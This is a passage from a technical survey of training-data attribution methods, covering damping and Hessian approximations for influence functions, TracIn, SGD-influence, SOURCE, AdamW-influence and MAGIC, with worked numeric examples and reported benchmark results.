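| Scores match further training for $k$ steps, but not retraining | Training this model for $k$ more steps without the example would leave the loss higher than training with it |
| Scores match only the PBRF | Cancelling the example's contribution, while holding the model near its current parameters and outputs, would raise the loss |
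| Scores match none of these | The example's gradient is similar to the test example's, after an adjustment for curvature |

A score in the last row can still help someone choose which examples to read first. It gives no reason to delete an example or to pay its owner, and its sign does not show whether the example helped or harmed the model.

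## Setting the damping and the curvature approximation

Anyone who computes influence scores for a large model has to choose a damping constant and a way to approximate the Hessian. Either choice can change how the training examples rank, even with the same model and data.

### Why flat directions dominate

An influence score sums contributions from many directions in parameter space. A direction with curvature $h$ contributes the product of the training and test gradients along it, divided by $h$. A direction with curvature 0.01 therefore gets 100 times the weight of one with curvature 1. Errors in estimating the curvature also matter more when the curvature is small. Mistaking a curvature of 0.01 for 0.005 doubles the contribution, while the same absolute error in a curvature of 1 changes it by about half a percent.

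Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, so the weight of a direction with curvature $h$ becomes $1/(h+\lambda)$. This hardly changes the weight of directions with curvature much larger than $\lambda$, and it limits the weight of a flat direction to $1/\lambda$. The table applies damping to the earlier quadratic example, in which training stopped after 100 steps.

| Curvature | Actual effect | No damping | Damping of 0.095 |
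|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 10 | undefined | 10.5 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 | 11.8 |

A damping of 0.095 gives the right effect at a curvature of 0.01, but it underestimates the effect by about 9% in the steep direction and by about 22% at a curvature of 0.2. No single constant matches every row, and the best constant also depends on how long training ran. After 1,000 steps, matching the effect at a curvature of 0.01 would require a damping of only 0.006.

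Damping can also change the ranking of training examples. Suppose the test gradient is 1 in both a steep direction ($h=1$) and a flat one ($h=0.01$). Example A has a gradient of 1 in the steep direction only, and example B has a gradient of 0.05 in the flat direction only. Without damping, A scores 1 and B scores 5. With a damping of 0.095, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.48. The ranking reverses at a damping of about 0.042. As damping grows large, all directions get nearly equal weight and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient products.

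### What each approximation discards

The Gauss-Newton matrix removes negative curvature by leaving out part of the Hessian. For a model with one parameter $\theta$ and one output $u$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2\ell}{d\theta^2}=\ell''(u)\left(\frac{du}{d\theta}\right)^2+\ell'(u)\,\frac{d^2u}{d\theta^2}.$$

Gauss-Newton keeps the first term, which can't be negative if the loss is convex in the output. It drops the second, which depends on the curvature of the network's output with respect to the parameters. The second term is zero when the model fits an example perfectly, because $\ell'(u)$ is then zero, so dropping it matters less late in training.

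The matrix is still far too large to invert. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has a trillion entries. Most software ignores curvature between layers and simplifies each layer's block. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the block with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In this example, the two matrices have two million entries in total.

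K-FAC treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent. For example, a layer with one weight might have an input of 2 and an output gradient of 0 on half the examples, and an input of 0 and an output gradient of 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient is the input times the output gradient, which is zero on every example, so the true curvature is zero. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which are both 2, and gets 4.

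EK-FAC, an extension of K-FAC, would correct this error by measuring the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions. With more weights, the directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification lowers the LDS. They trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retrainings for each setting. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The table shows how much each of the four steps from the full Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total fall in LDS for an eight-layer network.

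| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

These are shares of a total that shrinks as training converges, so 47% at 1,000 epochs may be small in absolute terms. The experiment also ignored curvatures below 0.0001 instead of using damping. Since damping reduces the effect of errors in small curvatures, the shares could be different for damped scores. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC did not clearly improve on K-FAC for their language models, although they compressed the gradients first.

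### Iterative solvers and ASTRA

An iterative solver avoids these structural assumptions. To find $x=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $v$ is the test gradient, it repeats

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k-v\big].$$

Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector, which software can do without storing the matrix. LiSSA, the version Koh and Liang used, estimates the product from small random batches of data.

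The solver is slow in flat directions because the step size $\alpha$ has to stay below about one over the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 1,000 and the damping is 0.01, the error in a perfectly flat direction takes about 70,000 steps to halve. Convergence can be much faster when the curvatures are less spread out. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy rose steeply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off.

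Stopping the solver early has nearly the same effect as extra damping, so a user who does this with the damping set to zero is still damping the scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives the extra damping after $J$ steps as roughly $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J = 100$ steps, that is 0.1, close to the 0.095 in the quadratic example. The values are close because an undamped solver that starts from zero follows the same formula as the early-stopped training run.

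Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's directions are correct and that only the curvature along them is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the directions become less accurate as networks get deeper. This error remains in EK-FAC, while an iterative solver such as LiSSA can reduce its error by taking more steps.

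The ASTRA algorithm, which *Better Training Data Attribution* introduces, combines the two. It multiplies each correction by the inverse of the damped EK-FAC matrix $P$:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k-v\big].$$

If the iteration starts from zero, with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping constants, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. Where EK-FAC is accurate, the error shrinks equally fast in flat and steep directions.

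The experiments covered tabular data, images and text, with GPT-2 as the largest model. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so differences in LDS came from how accurately each solved the same equation. ASTRA's LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On ResNet-9, an image classifier, averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers.

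ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, but it has to repeat them for every test example, although it computes the EK-FAC matrix only once. The LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, which means the flat directions also carry signal. Damping them suppresses errors but loses some of that signal, so more damping is not always better.

### Tuning the damping without retraining

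In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (NeurIPS, 2025), Wang, Deng and colleagues tested how much such settings matter. They compared three ways of computing influence functions (explicit inversion for the last layer, conjugate gradient and LiSSA) with TracIn, TRAK and LoGra, which also projects gradients. The models were a small network on handwritten digits, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They varied one or two settings at a time and measured the LDS against 50 retrained models.

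Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting, and the best values differed between datasets and models. With conjugate gradient, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Some of that gain may have come from the solver, which ran for only 10 steps by default. More damping evens out the curvatures, so the solver gets closer to the answer in the same number of steps.

Damping also interacted with the number of dimensions to which TRAK and LoGra project the gradients. Park and colleagues were puzzled that TRAK's LDS fell when they kept more dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too little damping. With 8,192 dimensions and little damping, TRAK did poorly, but with tuned damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS.

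Tuning is hard because ordinary validation scores don't measure whether an attribution is accurate. The LDS does, but it requires retraining the model on different subsets of the data, often hundreds of times. The retrained models don't depend on the damping, so the same ones can be used to test every value, but for a large model even one set may take too much compute.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose an indicator that uses only the trained model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-odds on a test example and $F$ the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average over training examples of the loss gradient times its own transpose. Then

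$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g.$$

The indicator $\xi$ is a weighted average of the factors $1/(h+\lambda)$ divided by their root mean square. It is close to 1 when damping makes the factors nearly equal, and small when a few flat directions have much larger factors than the rest. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the squared test gradient is a tenth as large in the flatter one, $\xi$ is 0.33 without damping and reaches 0.5 at a damping of about 0.048.

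For each candidate damping, the procedure averages $\xi$ over some test examples, then picks the damping that brings the average closest to 0.5. In six settings, ranging from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer, this generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and often an LDS close to the best. It also worked for TRAK. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently.

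The theory only partly supports the rule. Wang and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that a little damping is usually better than none. They also derive a condition under which more damping would raise a measure closely related to the LDS. One side of that condition is $\xi$. Computing the other side requires retrained models, so they replace it with 0.5, chosen because it worked in their experiments. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The rule is designed to produce a good ranking, so it does not ensure that the scores have the right size.

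### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix. They sample many parameter settings near the trained model and record the loss on each example at each setting. If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together, then giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss. The Bayesian influence function is

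$$\text{BIF}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\ell_{\text{test}}(w)\big),$$

where the parameters $w$ come from a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\ell_i(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-\hat w\|^2\Big).$$

The first term favours settings with a low training loss, and the second keeps them near the trained parameters $\hat w$. If the training loss is a convex quadratic and the individual losses are nearly linear, the covariance equals the damped influence estimate, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

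For the points 2, 4 and 9 with $\gamma=0$, the covariances are 2.06, 0.72 and −2.61, compared with influence estimates of 2, 0.67 and −2.67. The difference of about 0.06 comes from the curvature of the individual losses, which the usual formula omits. The leave-one-out values are 5.25, 1.25 and 0, so the covariance is no better than the influence estimate at predicting the effect of deletion here. It still describes the effect of a small change in an example's weight.

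To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained model and repeatedly take a small gradient step, add a pull back towards $\hat w$, and add random noise. They usually run several of these chains. The user chooses the step size, the strength of the pull, the number of draws and an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the training loss restricts the samples. Changing the strength of the pull or the inverse temperature changes what the score measures, and Kreer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them.

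On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, the method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger sets of training examples and slightly beat it on smaller ones. Both did better than TRAK and gradient products. But EK-FAC was about five times faster, and it was more accurate on Pythia-14M, a small language model. Kreer and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

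The Bayesian method took about a hundredth as long as EK-FAC on the largest language models timed, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. No models were retrained at that scale, so the comparison shows that the Bayesian method is faster, but not that the two are equally accurate.

Most of EK-FAC's computation happens once, before any query, so its average computation per query falls as the number of queries grows. The Bayesian method evaluates every training and test example at every draw, so scoring a million training examples with 2,000 draws would take two billion loss evaluations. The Bayesian method is better suited to a short list of candidates, or to scoring individual words within a text, since one set of draws gives the influence of every word on every other.

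### When parameters are many relative to data

The influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset, even when the inverse is exact. A Newton step instead uses the curvature of the data that remain after deletion. It is exact when the loss is quadratic, but it requires a new inversion for every set of deleted examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how large the two errors are for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. For $n$ examples, $d$ parameters and $k$ random deletions, the Newton step's average error in the parameters grows like $kd/n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average gap between the influence function and the Newton step grows like

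$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

For one deletion, the influence function's error is therefore about $\sqrt d$ times as large, or ten times with 100 parameters. The influence function misses a fraction of the shift roughly equal to the example's leverage, which is typically about $d/n$. The proof requires both $d$ and $k$ to be well below $\sqrt n$, though Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar behaviour beyond that range.

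Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence function divides each example's estimated shift by one minus its leverage. If all examples have similar leverage, this changes the size of the scores but hardly affects their ranking. That helps explain why ordinary influence functions often rank groups of examples well while underestimating their effects. On a dataset of cat and dog images, however, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the uncorrected scores also ranked groups wrongly.

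Rescaling each example separately is not enough when many are deleted at random. Suppose a model predicts the mean of 1,000 points and 100 of them are removed. The actual shift is 1.111 times the influence estimate, because the remaining data have 90% of the curvature. Each point's leverage is 0.001, so rescaling each example separately gives a factor of only 1.001. The newer paper also multiplies by $n/(n-k)$, here 1,000/900, which brings the factor to 1.112. In experiments on artificial data and film reviews, using both corrections was much more accurate than using the first alone for large random deletions.

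These results concern convex models. With more parameters than examples and no regularisation, a linear regression can fit every example exactly. Each leverage is then 1, so the correction would divide by zero. Regularising the model during training reduces the leverages, and with strong regularisation the ordinary and rescaled scores agree. Damping only the influence formula does not have this effect, because it leaves the model unchanged.

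*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors in TRAK for models with fewer parameters than examples. The error from linearising the network can be as large as the influence itself. The formula for deleting one example adds little error, but projecting the gradients can add a lot, because it shrinks large influences more than small ones.

A simulation with 200 parameters compared the influence of training examples on themselves, which should be large, with their influence on unrelated examples. The 5th percentile of self-influence was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated examples. TRAK reduced this ratio to 1.42 when it projected gradients to three quarters of their original dimensions. When it projected them to a tenth, the ratio was 0.42, so the two groups overlapped. TRAK can therefore separate very influential examples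 from irrelevant ones if the projection keeps enough dimensions, but its exact ranking of examples is unreliable.

### An order of work

The best damping can change with the checkpoint or the output function, so both should be fixed first. For logistic regression or another small convex model, the exact Hessian with the rescaled correction is usually feasible to compute. For a neural network, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix with EK-FAC is a reasonable start.

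It makes sense to set the damping next by trying values a factor of ten apart, computing $\xi$ for each, and then trying finer steps around the value whose $\xi$ is closest to 0.5. If retrained models are available, the choice should instead be the value with the highest LDS on some of those models, with the rest kept aside for the final test. Anyone using projected gradients should tune the damping again whenever the number of dimensions changes.

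The solver can then be checked at that damping by doubling the number of steps and comparing the rankings. This is a better check than the remaining error in the equation, which can be small even when the solution has a large error in a flat direction, because the small curvature there multiplies the error. For the plain solver, $1/(\alpha J)$ should also be well below the chosen damping, or the number of steps will set much of the effective damping. If the EK-FAC ranking changes a lot after 200 steps of ASTRA, the Kronecker approximation was determining much of the order.

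Another test is to halve the damping. If the scores barely change, the exact value is unimportant. If nearly every score doubles, the relevant curvatures are far below the damping, and the ranking is almost the same as one from plain gradient products. If some scores double and others stay the same, the damping determines how much the flat directions count, and the order of those examples depends on the damping value.

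The top-ranked examples should also stay much the same across all damping values that give an indicator between 0.4 and 0.6. If they don't, the user can't tell from the trained model alone which ranking is right, and needs retrained models to decide.

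## Following the training run instead of assuming convergence

The influence function assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but training rarely ends at one. Another approach is to retrace the steps of the training run and estimate how each example affected them. This does not require assuming convergence, but it requires records of the run, and the estimates tend to get worse as the run gets longer.

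Three training steps are enough to compare the methods. We train the one-parameter model on the points 2, 9 and 4, one at a time, in that order, starting from a prediction of 0 with a learning rate of 0.25. Each step moves the prediction halfway to the current point, so it goes from 0 to 1, then to 5, then to 4.5. The validation target is still 4, so the validation loss falls from 16 to 9, then to 1, then to 0.25.

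### TracIn: crediting each step to its example

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, the simplest method. In its ideal form, TracIn scores a training example by the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it. Training on the 2, then the 9, then the 4 gives them scores of 7, 8 and 0.75. The scores always add up to the whole fall in loss, here 15.75, but they depend on the order of training. If the 9 had come first, it would have moved the prediction from 0 to 4.5 and scored 15.75 by itself.

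The ideal form requires training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic. With a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the change by the learning rate times the product of the training and test gradients, which splits into one term per example. On a small digit classifier, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step.

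Saving the parameters at every step is impractical, so the version that people use, TracInCP, takes gradients only at saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)^\top\nabla L(z',\theta_i),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate before checkpoint $i$. The formula treats training as if it visited each example once between checkpoints. It needs a handful of saved models and one gradient per example at each of them, with no Hessian.

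TracIn's results depend on which checkpoints it uses. Gradients are small late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. To test TracIn on label errors, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list, while influence functions found less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer. Different checkpoints also exposed different errors, with more deer and frogs early on and more trucks later.

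But a TracIn score does not estimate the effect of removing an example, as the three-step run shows.

| Training point | TracIn score (ideal) | Final prediction without its step | Rise in final loss without its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.25 | −0.19 |
| 9 | 8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 |

The 2 gets nearly as much credit as the 9, although skipping it would have slightly improved the final model. The 2 moved the prediction from 0 to 1 when any move towards 4 reduced the loss a lot, but the next two steps undid three quarters of that move. The two measures agree for the 4 only because no step came after it.

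Garima and colleagues prefer their measure to deletion because deletion undervalues duplicated examples. This argument is good when the goal is to divide credit for one run's progress, but it doesn't help someone decide which examples to delete.

### SGD-influence: carrying a change through later steps

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, define an example's influence by comparing the training run with a hypothetical second run. Both runs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains in small batches with plain gradient steps. The second run has the same starting point and the same batches, but leaves the example out wherever it appeared. The example's SGD-influence is the difference between the two runs' parameters.

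To estimate this difference without a second run, let $d_t$ be the gap between the two runs before step $t$. If the batch at step $t$ does not contain the example, both runs use the same data, and their gradients differ by roughly the batch Hessian $H_t$ times the gap. So

$$d_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t.$$

If the batch contains the example, the second run also omits that example's share of the step, which adds $\eta_t/b$ times its gradient to the gap between the runs, where $b$ is the batch size. In the three-step run, the Hessian is 2 and the learning rate is 0.25, so each later step halves the gap. Skipping the 2 creates a gap of −1, and two later steps reduce it to −0.25, exactly the change in the table.

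The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. At each step, it takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each example in the batch to get that step's contribution to the example's score. It then multiplies the vector by $I-\eta_tH_t$ and moves to the previous step. One backward pass scores all the training examples for one test example, and its computation grows with the length of training just as training's does.

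Storage is a harder problem, because the method needs the parameters, batch and learning rate from every step. For a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps, the parameters alone would take about 10 terabytes. In 2024, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had about 300,000 parameters. For larger models, people unrolled only the last epoch, which leaves out any effect an example had earlier in training.

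The approximation can also fail. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when longer runs use a smaller learning rate. The definition is also narrow, because its second run keeps the original batches and only leaves a gap where the deleted example was. Deleting an example and retraining would usually change the batches from that point on.

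### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the storage by dividing training into segments. Their method, SOURCE, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each segment. Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and a direction with curvature $h$. Giving extra weight to an example in that segment shifts the parameters in proportion to

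$$-g\,\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kh}}{h},$$

where $g$ is the example's average gradient in that direction. The segment also multiplies any shift left over from earlier segments by $e^{-\eta Kh}$.

The second factor lets the method handle training in stages. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then for 100 steps on another, with a learning rate of 0.1. After the second stage, less than a ten-thousandth of the first dataset's effect remains in a direction with curvature 1, while 90% remains in a direction with curvature 0.01. An ordinary influence function can't capture this difference because it uses only the final parameters.

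With a single segment, the formula is nearly the one for the quadratic example in the section on convergence. It also has almost the same shape as $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and the learning rate and length of training give a value for the damping.

Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints and estimated the curvature at each with EK-FAC, so scoring took about six times as much computation as an influence function. The method estimates the average effect of an example over possible batch orders, so it requires no record of when training used each one. On models up to the size of GPT-2 (120 million parameters), it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in stages. Its main weakness is that it assumes gradients and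 curvature are constant within each segment of training. Where they change quickly, the user needs more segments and more computation.

### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

The formulas for TracIn and SGD-influence assume plain gradient steps. Most language models instead train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient. Apart from weight decay, each step moves the parameter by

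$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant.

The plain formula leaves out some effects of removing an example from such a run. The example's gradient stays in both averages and keeps affecting later steps. The division by $\sqrt v$ also rescales the effect differently for each parameter, and $v$ depends on the example too. On the first step, after AdamW's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, $m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt v$ is its absolute value. Every parameter therefore moves by $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If removing an example changes a gradient from 0.003 to 0.002, plain gradient descent takes a step one third smaller, but AdamW takes the same step as before.

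Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They sort the errors of these methods into three kinds:

- **Configuration errors** come from a formula that does not match the actual training, such as the wrong optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule.
- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations, mainly the assumption that effects are proportional to small changes.
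- **System errors** come from rounding and from hardware that does not give identical results each time. They affect real retraining too, and were small.

A log of the run is enough to get the batches and schedule right, so the main remaining configuration error is the optimiser. To correct it, the researchers derived AdamW-influence, which tracks how a change affects the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. It needs about three times as much working memory and computation as the SGD version. On the language models, they applied both versions to small random selections of the parameters and averaged the results over ten selections.

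The ground truth is the change in validation loss when one example is left out of one update and the run otherwise continues unchanged. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
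| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The formula has to match the training run, so the AdamW formula is not better in general. For a small digit classifier trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.71 and the AdamW formula only 0.05.

Even the right formula becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse. Errors also build up over the remaining steps. These runs were all short, with fewer than 100 steps. For GPT-2 on 256-token blocks of text at the higher learning rate, going from 48 to 96 steps cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At the lower rate, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.785.

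Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that uses only the original training run to estimate the size of the error in each example's score. On digit classifiers, the formula's ranking of these errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking, so it could flag less reliable scores.

### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight and computes the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to those weights. It differentiates through every step of the optimiser, including Adam's running averages, without approximating the Hessian or leaving out any parameters.

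The REPLAY algorithm makes this feasible. It goes backwards through training like SGD-influence, but saves only a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. For a run of $T$ steps, it needs about $T+T\log T$ training steps and memory for about $\log T$ states. In practice, computing the scores for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

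| Method | What it stores | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | A few checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| SGD-influence | Parameters, batch and learning rate at every step | A backward pass through every step for each test example |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints | Gradients and EK-FAC curvature at each checkpoint |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimiser averages at every step, for some of the parameters | About three times the work of the matching SGD version |
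| MAGIC | About $\log T$ full training states at a time | Three to five training runs' worth for each test example |

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it predicts the effect of a deletion by extending a straight line from the original run. This works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many ordinary training recipes are not smooth. In Adam, for instance, the slope of $\sqrt v$ grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root to prevent this. They also found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only the steps after that, though the early steps then get no scores.

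With a smooth recipe, MAGIC does far better than earlier methods. When a random 1% of the training data was removed, its LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes as well as their order. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%.

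Part of this lead comes from a difference in what the methods predict. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the data order, so they predict what would have happened in one particular run, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average run.

### The arithmetic study: a full run that overflowed

Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to models learning arithmetic from scratch, in the study whose short windows were described in the section on convergence. Half the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures and code traces. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, and the test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

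The full run of the 86-million-parameter model had 30,518 steps. MAGIC's backward pass carries one vector through all of them, the sensitivity of the test loss to the state of training, and this vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even the lower rate gives

$$1.004^{30{,}518}\approx10^{53}.$$

Single precision can hold numbers up to about $3\times10^{38}$. A vector that starts with size 1 and grows by 0.5% a step passes that limit after about 17,800 steps, so the first 42% of the run has no usable scores. In the experiment, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

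Computing with more digits would not have solved the problem. The loss can't change by anything close to $10^{53}$, so a derivative that large can describe only the effect of extremely small changes in an example's weight. Deleting an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, which is far too large a change for the derivative to describe.

Lee and colleagues next capped the size of the vector during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 on two training seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, these values are compatible with chance or with a moderate correlation, but not with one near 0.96. The cap distorts the scores by shrinking those from early steps relative to those from late ones.

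The 100-step windows that worked so much better came from a 152-million-parameter model at four stages of learning. The researchers checked each window against 48 retrainings, each of which left out 1% of the window's data. The LDS was 0.86 in the window where the model had just begun to solve test problems and 0.99 in the other windows.

The scores that Lee and colleagues gave to blocks of 512 tokens reflected the training run more than the data. They compared training windows that contained the same blocks but differed in batch size, optimiser or the constant inside Adam's square root, and the correlations between the block rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. The rankings carried over no better between training seeds. Someone who used them to choose blocks for the next model would be choosing almost at random.

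Patterns across whole formats did carry over. When the skill was first emerging, worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The worked examples were in the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the near-zero average score clearly did not mean that the format could be removed without harm.

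### Why the two results differ

Both studies removed 1% of the data, so the size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference. The overflow comes from the length of training. The CIFAR-10 run in the MAGIC experiments had only 600 steps, over which growth of 0.4% a step compounds to a factor of 11.

But length can't be the whole explanation. On the 86-million-parameter arithmetic model, the LDS fell to 0.28 for a window of 200 steps and −0.08 for one of 400, even though the same growth rate would have multiplied the vector by only about five. Yet in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) got an LDS of 0.91 using MAGIC on a CIFAR-10 run of 2,000 steps.

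The learning rate is a likely factor. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and reached an LDS of 0.995 over 256 steps of AdamW. Their peak learning rate was 0.000005, while the rate for the arithmetic windows was 40 times higher. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates make the estimates worse.

The starting point may matter too. The TinyStories and Gemma experiments began with a pretrained model, and the Gemma run trained only a small set of added parameters. The arithmetic model started from random parameters and had to learn a new skill, so its early training may have been much less smooth. Its full run also used batches of only 64 blocks, compared with 1,000 images in the CIFAR-10 run. An arithmetic window with batches of 64 had an LDS of 0.08, while windows with batches of 512 reached 0.97 or more.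 The windows with larger batches were also shorter, so the experiments can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

Lee and colleagues had difficulty smoothing the arithmetic run. With no constant inside Adam's square root, even short windows gave infinite or undefined scores. A constant of $10^{-6}$ made the windows work, but at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic. They found no setting that let the model learn and also kept the full-run scores stable.

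Nobody has taken one model from the first set-up to the second by changing one thing at a time. Until someone does, MAGIC's high scores are good evidence about runs of a few hundred to a few thousand steps with a smooth recipe, especially fine-tuning, but weak evidence about pretraining from scratch.

### Sharing replays among test examples

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass, or replay, for every test example. A single CIFAR-10 image took about 15 minutes on one GPU, which was faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, but 500 images would take about five days.

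One replay is enough to compute exact data values for the average validation loss, however many validation examples there are. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of test losses returns the same weighted sum of their scores.

Individual scores for many test examples are harder to compute. These scores form a table with a row for each test example and a column for each training example, and each replay gives a weighted sum of the rows. Chen and colleagues run a limited number of replays and approximate each row as closely as they can by combining these sums. To find the best combination for each row, they pair each replay with one forward pass through training.

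They offer two ways of choosing the mixes. MAGE uses the directions in which the test examples' gradients are largest overall, to minimize the total squared error in reconstructing the table. SPELL is designed for a high average LDS, and rescales the rows so that test examples with small scores count as much as those with large ones. The table shows the LDS for 500 test examples with 1% of the training data removed.

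| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | TinyStories, 50 replays | TinyStories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
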